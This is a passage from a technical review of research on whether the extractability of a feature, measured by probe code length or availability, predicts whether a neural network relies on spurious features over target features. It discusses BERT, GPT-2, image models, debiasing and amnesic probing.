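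The researchers wanted to measure the target by comparing target-only sentences with "neither" sentences, but they had no target-only sentences and used a substitute method. With the number sequences they could try both methods, which ranked the four targets in the same order. The direct method gave a somewhat longer code for three targets and a much longer one for the fourth, matching first and last numbers (607 kilobits against 398). The substitute therefore seems safe for ranking features that differ greatly, as those four do, but whether it ranks the closer English pairs correctly is unknown.

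### Area under the loss curve

Lovering and colleagues also tried a measure that takes less compute than code length, the area under the validation loss curve, which adds up a classifier's loss on held-out examples as it learns. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a small area. Code length is itself roughly the area under a learning curve, so the two measures should agree. The table compares how well the ratio predicts behaviour when computed from each. The first two columns use the old threshold, where strong prediction gives a negative value. The last two come from the published version, and their positive signs suggest that they use the average F-score.

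| Model | Threshold: code length | Threshold: area | Average score: code length | Average score: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.23 |

The correlation has the right sign for every pretrained model with either measure. Under both outcomes, code length is the better predictor for BERT and the area is better for T5, so a forecaster with a new model would not know which to choose. These differences may be chance, because they are about the size of the uncertainty in a correlation over 18 or 20 related pairs. The GloVe network's correlation of −0.58 with code length disappears with the area, which is another reason not to rely on it.

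### The same hypothesis with rewards

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* is the closest thing to a replication, but it trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model had to continue a film review from its opening. A separate sentiment model rewarded positive text if the opening had the target feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

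The researchers measured each feature's code length with five random seeds. The six tasks below are ordered from the hardest target to the easiest. The last column gives the spurious-only rate at which GPT-2 first earned high rewards on spurious-only openings.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
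| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, in second place if both symbols appear | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, in first place if both symbols appear | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order is exactly as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence is weaker than six tasks would suggest, because the first and last use the same two features with their roles swapped, and the researchers designed the count of spaces to be practically impossible to extract. The order of the two middle tasks is also uncertain, since their ratios are 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Four similar tasks with toxic text gave broadly the same result, as did a larger GPT-2. For the larger model, the researchers used the smaller model's code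 lengths because of hardware limits. Those code lengths still predicted the larger model's reliance, which fits the suspicion that much of the ranking depends on the features rather than the individual model.

Unlike the English sentences of Lovering and colleagues, these tasks included target-only openings. More spurious-only examples clearly raised the reward on target-only openings in the rating task, but not in most of the others. GPT-2 may have learned to treat the three kinds of opening it had seen as separate cases, without learning that the target feature was what mattered. When the target was the count of spaces and there were many spurious-only examples, its reward on openings with both features fell sharply, probably because it had learned to write negative text every time. As with the million-word RoBERTa models, the spurious-only examples removed the shortcut but did not teach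 the model to use the target feature.

The researchers also excluded any run that did poorly on openings with neither feature, arguing that people normally discard models that training failed to improve. The forecast therefore applies only to the remaining runs.

They also repeated the experiment with number sequences. The four targets were the same, but the vocabulary was only ten digits and the model was a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. The targets had the same order of difficulty, but the ratios were 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29. For matching first and last numbers, the ratio was about 300 times higher than in the LSTM. The ratio can therefore help rank pairs measured in the same way, but a threshold learned in one experiment won't carry over to another.

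### Whether extractability causes reliance

All of these results are correlations across features that differ in many ways besides code length. A feature that is common in pretraining text, for example, might have a short code, but the model might use it readily for some other reason. Lovering and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship. They also define "use" of a feature as agreement between it and the model's predictions, so they do not claim that the feature produces those predictions.

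They suggest testing this directly by first training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing, which might make grammatical features easier to extract, and then fine-tuning it on the ambiguous data. If extractability matters, the model should need fewer spurious-only examples than one that skipped the intermediate task. The test would also need a comparison task of similar length that does not teach grammar, since extra training could change a model's behaviour in other ways. No published study seems to have run this test with measured code lengths.

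*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) comes nearest to a causal test, because it changed the pretraining data. The researchers varied how often a particular token appeared in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on a related task with or without a spurious correlation. They conclude that if a model learned to extract relevant information in pretraining, fine-tuning is likely to use that ability. They argue that when the ability was only weakly relevant, fine-tuning changed it as little as possible and added a small "wrapper" that exploited the spurious correlation. When the models were fine-tuned with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored some of the pretraining ability and reduced performance on the new task. This supports a causal role for pretraining, but the researchers manipulated the frequency of a token, so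 it remains open whether shortening a feature's code, with everything else unchanged, would make a model rely on it more.

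## When an easier but less reliable feature wins in image models

To test whether ease of extraction causes reliance, an experimenter has to make a feature easier to extract without changing how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this with artificial data in which predictivity and availability can be set separately. Availability is how easily a model can pick up and use a feature, whatever its predictivity. The paper's "core" and "shortcut" features correspond to the target and spurious features in this report.

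### Two features with separate controls

Each example belongs to a class $y$, either −1 or +1, and has two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the spurious feature and $z_t$ for the target. Both come from bell curves with variance 1, centred on $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_t$, and within a class they have a correlation of 0.6. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so its predictivity is

$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)=\Phi(\mu_i)$$

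where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. When both features have a predictivity of 0.9, they point to different classes in about 12% of examples, and each is right in half of those.

The model doesn't see $z_s$ and $z_t$ directly. It sees a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_t w_t z_t$$

where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification $\alpha$ makes a feature's numbers larger or smaller without affecting how well it predicts the class. Hermann and colleagues intend it to cover both repeating a feature in many places and giving it a wider range. Their other control, nesting, passes a feature through layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so a model has to undo more steps to recover it.

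### Bias compared with the best classifier

Some use of the spurious feature is sensible when it carries information about the class. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible on this distribution. They tested both on a 30-by-30 grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_t$ and computed

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{t,i})\Big|\right)$$

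Here $n$ is the number of grid points and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer at point $i$, coded as 0 or 1. A model's reliance is 1 if it follows only the spurious feature, −1 if it follows only the target, and 0 if it uses them equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

A network can have a positive bias and still rely more on the target than on the spurious feature. When the spurious feature's predictivity is 0.85 and the target's is 0.9, the optimal classifier gives the target about two and a half times as much weight, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 would still rely slightly more on the target. If the spurious feature's predictivity falls to about 0.78, the optimal classifier ignores it entirely, because it adds no information about the class beyond what the target provides.

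### Depth and nonlinearity add to the bias

The standard network was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 units, and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could also prefer a spurious feature that was less predictive than the target. Hermann and Lampinen had already seen networks prefer a linear feature to a more predictive XOR feature, but those features differed in kind. Here the features differ only in amplification and predictivity, so this is better evidence that availability itself affects which feature a network uses.

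Network design also mattered. Hermann and colleagues amplified a spurious feature with a predictivity of 0.85 to 64 times the size of the target and found that deeper networks were more biased toward it. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but adding one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks also preferred an easily recovered feature to one nested under several random layers.

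### The kernel argument

To explain the difference between linear and nonlinear models, Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide two-layer networks. Training such a network is approximately regression with a fixed neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel and the data determine a few basic functions, and the trained network is a combination of them.

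For a linear network on these data, there is only one basic function. Amplifying a feature changes the size of the coefficient on that function, which leaves the network's answers as they were. For a ReLU network there are two, and amplifying a feature changes the proportions of the mixture. Hermann and colleagues defined the network's sensitivity $\zeta_i$ to feature $i$ by how much the learned function changes when one rescales that feature. For small rescalings the two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative. They first differ at the ninth:

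$$|\zeta_s|-|\zeta_t|=C\,\big(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2-\alpha_t^2\mu_t^2\big),\qquad C>0$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. If the features are equally predictive, this is the more amplified one. A feature with a predictivity of 0.8 has a class mean of 0.84, so by this formula the network becomes more sensitive to it than to a feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once it is amplified about 1.5 times as much.

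The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since a difference that appears only in the ninth derivative is tiny for small rescalings. It also covers only two layers, so it can't explain the effect of depth. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together, whereas in the experiments the two classes overlap. Lim and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat risky" because real images are widely scattered. In their own analysis of linear networks, the sizes of the groups in the data can influence the final classifier only because the examples are spread out.

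### Linear models can be biased too

The finding that linear models are nearly unbiased doesn't hold for every dataset and loss. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which the target feature always gave the right class. The spurious feature agreed with the class 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the class only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

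Many linear rules separate these training examples perfectly. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent approaches the rule that has the smallest weights while keeping every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary. The spurious feature takes values of ±10, so a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the target. The spurious feature is wrong for about 100 examples, and the model fits those with small weights on the noise.

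Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error on inputs that contained no noise a model could use in this way, so the results are compatible. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that stop rewarding a model once it is confident enough. They prove that a linear model that is equally confident on every training example uses only the target, provided the target predicts the label perfectly and there are fewer inputs than examples.

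Lim and colleagues argue that such losses don't always help. They show that a strong penalty on confident answers brings the classifier to the one that squared error would produce, which can still favour the spurious feature. In their data, however, enlarging a feature doesn't enlarge its random scatter, so the feature also becomes more predictive. In Hermann and colleagues' data, amplification enlarges the signal and the scatter together, so predictivity stays constant.

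### The size of an object in a picture

For images, Hermann and colleagues measured a feature's availability by the number of pixels it occupies. Each 224 × 224 pixel image showed a circle and a square in random positions. The circle's colour depended on $z_s$ and the square's on $z_t$. The square covered 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle covered between one and five times as many.

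In ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights, the bias towards the circle grew with its size when both features had a predictivity of 0.9. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the networks were biased towards it even at lower predictivities. Colour carried the information in both shapes, so the bias can't be due to colour being easier than shape.

Another experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task was to classify the bird, and the bird's type matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they didn't. Both changes were far larger than for a Bayes-optimal classifier. Networks classifying celebrity portraits as "attractive" were similarly oversensitive to whether the person was smiling.

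Hermann and colleagues infer from this that the background is more available than the bird. Taken alone, this inference is circular as a forecast, because it infers availability from the behaviour that availability is supposed to predict. The comparison with the optimal classifier also somewhat favours the hypothesis. That classifier knows the type of bird in each image, while the network has to learn to identify it from about 1,200 photographs. A network that often misidentifies birds should give the background more weight than the optimal classifier does.

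Their direct manipulations are more convincing. They enlarged the bird, or altered the background by deleting patches, removing colour, blurring it or adding noise, and tested networks on images where bird and background pointed to different classes. As the background became less available, the networks classified more of these images by the bird. The same was true of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new linear readout trained, although pretraining reduced the reliance on the background. The readout result matters most for forecasting because it shows that changing a feature's availability can change what a classifier uses even when the representation was learned from other data.

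Pixel area may also explain part of the dispute over texture and shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* notes that the standard conflict images spread texture over both the object and the background, so texture covers more pixels than shape. When the researchers suppressed one feature at a time instead, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% with local shapes scrambled. With the same scrambling, a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% and people kept 76%. A network can therefore choose texture in a conflict image because it covers more pixels, and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs.

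### Architecture, data and batch size

The extra predictivity needed to outweigh lower availability also depends on the model. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on bit strings whose labels depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd number of ones. This task generalises Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature. Longer strings make the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. Small transformers handled flipped labels better than fully connected networks did, but handled long strings worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

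Paren also tested two competing features, one with 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85 and the other with varying length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. The easier feature had an advantage only when data were scarce. More data wouldn't help with a perfectly ambiguous training set.

More training data did not always lead networks to use the hard feature. Paren combined five easy features, each 60% predictive, with one hard feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the fully connected networks and the transformers both fitted their training data almost perfectly, but they usually failed to use the hard feature when it had 10 or more bits. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

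Training settings can also change which feature wins. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The networks learned colour first, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that computing each training step from the whole dataset favours the spurious feature and that small batches favour the target, but they assume that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature. A measurement taken before training would give the same forecast for every batch size.

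### Formal definitions of a shortcut

Hermann and colleagues define a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature. This excludes the perfectly ambiguous case, where the two features are equally predictive. Two papers from 2026 define the term formally.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features using conditional independence. A feature is spurious if, given the core feature, it helps predict the label in training but not in deployment. This definition fits Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, where the target feature is right only 90% of the time, so the spurious feature can add information. It doesn't fit Puli and colleagues' example, where the target feature already determines the label in training, yet the model relies on the spurious feature and fails. The spurious feature also adds no information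 when the training set is perfectly ambiguous. The definition therefore includes features that a model has a statistical reason to use, but excludes those it uses only because of its inductive bias.

Li and colleagues describe shortcuts as easy to learn but misleading, and their formal definition identifies one by a model's mistakes. They take pairs of inputs on which two features conflict, meaning that the pair shares a value of one feature and differs in the other. For feature $k$, they look at the pairs that differ only in $k$ and compute

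$$S_k=\Pr(\text{model gives both the same answer})-\Pr(\text{both have the same label})$$

A low $S_k$ means that the model treats inputs as different because feature $k$ differs, even though their labels are often the same. If $S_\alpha<S_\beta$, then feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to feature $\beta$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta-S_\alpha)/2$. A feature is "core" if two inputs share its value exactly when they share a label. A core feature is provably never a shortcut, and any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 provably has at least one shortcut.

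This definition applies to perfectly ambiguous training sets, provided there are test inputs on which the features conflict. It is also so broad that the model's own answers can count as a feature, which will generally have the maximum bias of 1 relative to the core if the model makes mistakes. Because the definition depends on a trained model's answers, researchers can use it to check a forecast but not to make one.

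### A probe can miss a feature's size

Amplification also exposes a weakness in using linear probes to make forecasts. Suppose that in Hermann and colleagues' inputs the target feature is 64 times smaller than the spurious one. A probe can choose a direction $u$ at right angles to $w_s$, and then

$$u\cdot x=\alpha_t\,(u\cdot w_t)\,z_t$$

The spurious feature is gone, so dividing by the constant $\alpha_t(u\cdot w_t)$ gives $z_t$ exactly. A linear probe with enough training can therefore recover either feature with 100% accuracy, whatever their relative size, while a nonlinear network trained on the same inputs would favour the larger one. Hermann and colleagues did not run this comparison, but the result follows from how they built the data.

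Real representations contain noise, so a very small feature would eventually become harder to decode. Until then, accuracy says nothing about size.

Nobody seems to have measured code lengths on data like these, but we can work out what should happen with a linear probe. The result depends on how the probe is trained.

- **Online code, few training steps.** Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, and the input then multiplies the weight again. At first, a feature's contribution to the output therefore grows with the square of its size. A feature 64 times smaller needs about 4,096 times as many steps. If every probe gets only as many steps as the larger feature needs, the probe for the smaller one will keep predicting close to 50–50 and use almost one bit per label. Code length would then show the difference.
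- **Online code, exact fit.** If the probe trains until it reaches the best possible fit, with no penalty on large weights, the smaller feature simply gets a weight 64 times larger. The predictions are the same, and so is the code length. The measure fails just as accuracy does.
- **Variational code.** This code charges for the weights, and the charge depends on the prior. With a standard normal prior, a weight of 3 costs about 6.5 bits because of its size, while a weight of 192 costs about 26,600. Sending 3,200 labels with no probe takes only 3,200 bits, so the probe would settle for a smaller weight and a longer code. With a prior that treats all orders of magnitude alike, large weights cost no more than small ones, and the variational code would miss the difference too.

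Lovering and colleagues' version trains the whole model to detect each feature. It should be the most likely to reflect a difference in size, because the classifier has the same architecture and starting weights as the model whose choice they want to predict. A forecaster who uses a frozen representation should at least limit the number of training steps and avoid whitening, which removes differences in size by rescaling every direction to the same variance.

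## Cases where extractability and reliance come apart

Lovering and colleagues measured code lengths before any training on the ambiguous data, to predict which feature the model would use. Many studies that seem to contradict them probed models after training, which measures what the finished model stores. These later measurements can be misleading about what the model uses, even where the earlier ones predict it correctly, because training can leave unused information in place and can make a feature easier or harder to extract.

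### Debiased models that store more of the bias

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed BERT models after training meant to stop them relying on shortcuts. Each debiasing method trains a weak model to pick up the shortcut, then uses its predictions to change the main model's training. Debiased focal loss multiplies the loss on each example by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the weak model's probability for the correct answer, so examples that the shortcut solves count for little. Product of experts multiplies the two models' predictions during training and uses only the main model afterwards. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to imitate a teacher model whose predictions are made less confident where the weak model is confident.

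The weak model either received the shortcut features directly, was much smaller than BERT, or trained on only a few thousand examples.

Mendelson and Belinkov then froze each finished model and trained linear probes on its summary vector for a sentence pair. The probes predicted whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise (overlap), whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, or whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words. Mendelson and Belinkov report the results as compression, the uniform code length divided by the online code length. A compression of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and higher values mean the feature is more extractable. The table shows some of the MNLI results, with each model's accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

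| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS accuracy, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS accuracy, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
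| Focal loss, small weak model | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

All eight debiased models relied less on both shortcuts than the ordinary fine-tuned model did, even though both shortcuts were more extractable from them. Anyone who inferred reliance from the probes would have wrongly concluded that the debiased models relied on the shortcuts more.

The pattern was less uniform elsewhere. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, confidence regularisation and one version of focal loss with a small weak model reduced reliance on overlap but also slightly lowered its compression, from 4.6 with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.2 and 4.1 respectively. For negative words on MNLI, compression rose from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, but accuracy on a set of hard examples hardly changed, and it fell for some models.

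Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated the gain in robustness with the gain in compression for seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. Six of the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, but each comes from only six to eight models and none is significant at the 5% level. In a better test, they varied only the focal loss parameter $\gamma$. Raising it from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, made both the overlap and subsequence shortcuts more extractable.

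The effect seems to be specific to the shortcuts. Nine general linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb, mostly became less extractable when BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI, and debiasing had little effect on how extractable they were.

Product of experts suggests one reason why this might happen. Training fits the product of the two models' predictions to the labels. If the product matches the true probabilities $p^*$, then for each possible answer $y$ the main model's prediction $p_m$ satisfies

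$$\log p_m(y\mid x)=\log p^*(y\mid x)-\log p_b(y\mid x)+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer. On an overlapping pair, the weak model leans towards "entailment", so the main model has to lean away from it. It can only do this if it can tell overlapping pairs from the rest. This is a sketch of a mechanism that nobody has tested in these models. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves point out that extractable bias isn't necessarily harmful. A model that checks word order only when the words match also needs to detect overlap.

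These results don't contradict the forecast, because the probes were run after training and nobody measured the target feature. However, all the models in the table except the random one started from the same pretrained BERT, which had a compression of 1.9 for overlap, and their HANS accuracy still ranged from 38.9% to 75.3%. A forecast made from the pretrained weights therefore applies only to a particular way of training.

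### Active learning that makes the shortcut harder to read out

In *ALVIN* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2024), lower reliance on shortcuts went with lower extractability. ALVIN is a method of active learning, which means choosing a few examples from a large unlabelled set for people to label. It looks for training examples that the model gets wrong or forgets during training, often ones where a shortcut fails. It then picks points in BERT's representation space between these examples and typical ones of the same class, and selects unlabelled examples near those points for labelling.

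Korakakis and colleagues compared ALVIN with six other ways of choosing examples, including random choice. After ten rounds of labelling on a natural language inference dataset, the compression of word overlap was 2.4 with ALVIN and between 3.1 and 3.8 with the other methods. The compression of negation was 2.2 with ALVIN and between 3.1 and 4.3 with the others. ALVIN's models also scored highest on tests designed to break these shortcuts, with 53.6% on the word-overlap test and 48.3% on the negation test. The next best scores were 48.7% and 43.3%.

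The agreement depends on ALVIN alone. In the published values for the other six methods, a shortcut's extractability had almost no relation to the models' accuracy on the matching test. The rank correlation between low compression and high accuracy is about 0 for negation and −0.2 for overlap.

More robust models had higher compression in most of Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments but lower compression here. So probing a finished model isn't enough to tell whether training has reduced its reliance on a shortcut.

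### Gender in retrieval models

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, studied dense retrieval models, which turn documents and queries into vectors and rank each document by the dot product of its vector with the query's. They took 25 copies of BERT, pretrained with different random seeds, and further trained each to give similar vectors to passages from the same document and different vectors to passages from different documents. They probed the vectors of short biographies for the subject's gender and occupation.

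Both features were more extractable after this training, with compression rising by 9% to 47% for gender and by 19% to 38% for occupation, depending on the seed. The ratio of gender's compression to occupation's fell, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expect the retrieval models to be somewhat less likely than BERT to use gender as a shortcut. They base this on the work of Lovering and colleagues and did not test it with ambiguous training data.

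They compared extractability with scores on 14 retrieval datasets, using 24 of the models and leaving out one seed that behaved very strangely. The two were generally poorly correlated. On the two most widely used datasets, both made of questions typed into search engines, neither gender nor occupation compression correlated with the scores.

This is weak evidence that extractability and reliance diverge. A retrieval score measures success, and most queries in these datasets don't depend on anyone's gender. The 24 models also had similar compression values, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Gender compression correlated strongly with the score on a subset of questions that specify gender, such as one about the first foreign-born first lady, but not on questions about things without a gender.

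Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether the models used gender information by deleting it from the vectors. Compression fell to 1.4, close to the minimum of 1. Scores fell by 5 points on gendered questions and stayed the same on neutral ones, so the models had been using the gender information. Scores on questions about men and questions about women fell by similar amounts, so the gap between them remained. Gender was therefore extractable and the models relied on it, but it didn't cause the gap. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect the documents or the questions, for instance because articles about women may be less informative.

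Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) had earlier found the opposite for language models used as classifiers, according to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. The more extractable gender was, the more biased the models were at classifying biographies and at coreference resolution (working out whom a word like "she" refers to). Removing gender information reduced the bias. A classifier can learn to associate "surgeon" with men from skewed training data, whereas a search engine can serve women worse because the documents available to it are poorer. "Gender bias" means different things in the two cases, and extractability should be expected to predict only bias that results from the model using gender to decide.

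### Information that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models store a feature that is useless for their training task. They trained models on only the MNLI pairs in which both sentences have a past-tense main verb, about 70,000 pairs. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a model predict the answer. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of pairs drawn from all of MNLI. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject is singular or plural, and again for the object.

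Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the two kinds of model. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on a recurrent network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on one trained on mixed pairs (chance is 50%). Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors that the network had to train from scratch, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

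Ravichander and colleagues found a similar result in an artificial task, where strings of the letters *a* and *b* counted as entailing one another if they began with the same letter. They inserted an irrelevant letter, *c*, at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect *c* from the network's representation well above chance, although smaller representations held less information about it. The network has to read every letter to build its representation, and the training loss doesn't penalize it for keeping some trace of *c*.

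They also tried a version in which *c* appeared whenever the answer was "entailed". This made the training set perfectly ambiguous between two features, the letter *c* and the matching first letters. But they measured only task and probe accuracy for this version, so the experiment doesn't show which rule the network followed.

These results show that high probe accuracy for tense isn't evidence that an inference model uses tense. They don't undermine predictions of which feature a fine-tuned model will use, because those predictions concern features that both predict the label, and a model gains nothing from relying on a feature that is constant or random. The networks were also older types, either recurrent or simple sums of word vectors, and the researchers left transformers such as BERT to later work.

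### Erasing a feature to see whether behaviour changes

Amnesic probing tests reliance more directly. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. If BERT uses the property, the predictions should suffer. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues later used for gender. The method first trains a linear probe for the property. For a yes-or-no property, the probe has a single list of weights $w$, and the method replaces each representation $h$ by

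$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Since $w\cdot h'=0$, that probe can no longer tell the two labels apart. Another probe might still detect the property along a different direction, so the method trains a new one on the altered representations and repeats the deletion. It stops when no linear probe is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

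Deleting directions could damage the predictions regardless of what the directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. For the results in the table, BERT sees the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict, and gets about 94% of words right before any deletion.

| Property removed from the last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
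|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could extract phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information made the model's predictions very slightly better. Removing part-of-speech information made them much worse. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt the predictions was within 0.09 of zero.

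The comparison is rough because the method removed a different number of directions for each property. For grammatical relations it removed nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, so removing the same number at random was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. This restored performance for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the method had removed other useful information too. They caution that the method removes only information that a linear probe can find, along with anything that happens to correlate with that information.

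Whether a feature appears unused also depends on which layer is tested. Removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer tests only whether the final prediction step uses it. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end from the last layer lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, and removing it from a middle layer lowered accuracy more. BERT may use phrase structure in earlier layers to work out which words are likely, then retain information about it that it no longer uses.

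Other interventions have supported probes' findings. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's representations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. But a researcher can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether the model uses the feature.

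Amnesic probing so far provides little evidence on whether extractability predicts which feature a fine-tuned model will use. The experiments used pretrained BERT without fine-tuning it, and no two features competed to explain a label. Pagani and colleagues' 2026 erasure test on Chronos has the same limit, since they did not train Chronos further. Erasure could test this prediction if someone removed a feature from the pretrained model before fine-tuning and checked whether the model then used the competing one.

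### Disagreements that count against the forecast

Fewer results involve a measurement taken before training. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) compared the layers of a pretrained model that gave the best probe scores with the layers that mattered when they fine-tuned the model on the same task. To find which layers mattered, they gave chosen layers random weights before fine-tuning. These were not the same layers that gave the best probe scores, so probing a frozen model can give a wrong prediction of what fine-tuning will use. Because the experiment compared layers instead of competing features, it is stronger evidence against measuring extractability with frozen probes than against the hypothesis that extractability predicts reliance. Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning the whole model to measure each code length.

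The 25 BERT copies differed considerably in how extractable gender was, but those differences had mostly disappeared after the copies were trained for retrieval. If training evens out such differences, measuring them beforehand won't help predict which copy will rely on gender more. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not check this, because they compared retrieval scores only with the extractability measured after training.

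Extractability failed more clearly to predict reliance in Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models, though there it was measured by accuracy, not code length. The models' control scores were near-perfect and gave no indication that the models would rely on grammar over sentence length but on title case over grammar. Among the code-length results, the main failure is GPT-2, whose ratio was of little use for predicting how many contrary examples it needed.

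Work from 2026 hasn't yet produced a decisive counterexample. Lim and colleagues measured shortcuts they had already identified from a trained network's answers. Park and colleagues made successful predictions from shape decodability, but texture was unreliable during training, so the labels themselves favored using shape.

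## Probe accuracy, code length, learning speed and Bayesian evidence compared

Some of the disagreements between studies may come from how they measured extractability. For example, the control scores that failed to predict RoBERTa's preferences were accuracies, while most of the successful forecasts for language models used code lengths. The usual measures all describe a probe's learning curve. Accuracy reflects the end of the curve, code length reflects the area under it, and learning speed is how early it falls. Bayesian evidence corresponds to the area under an ideal learner's curve.

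### Evidence as a sum of losses

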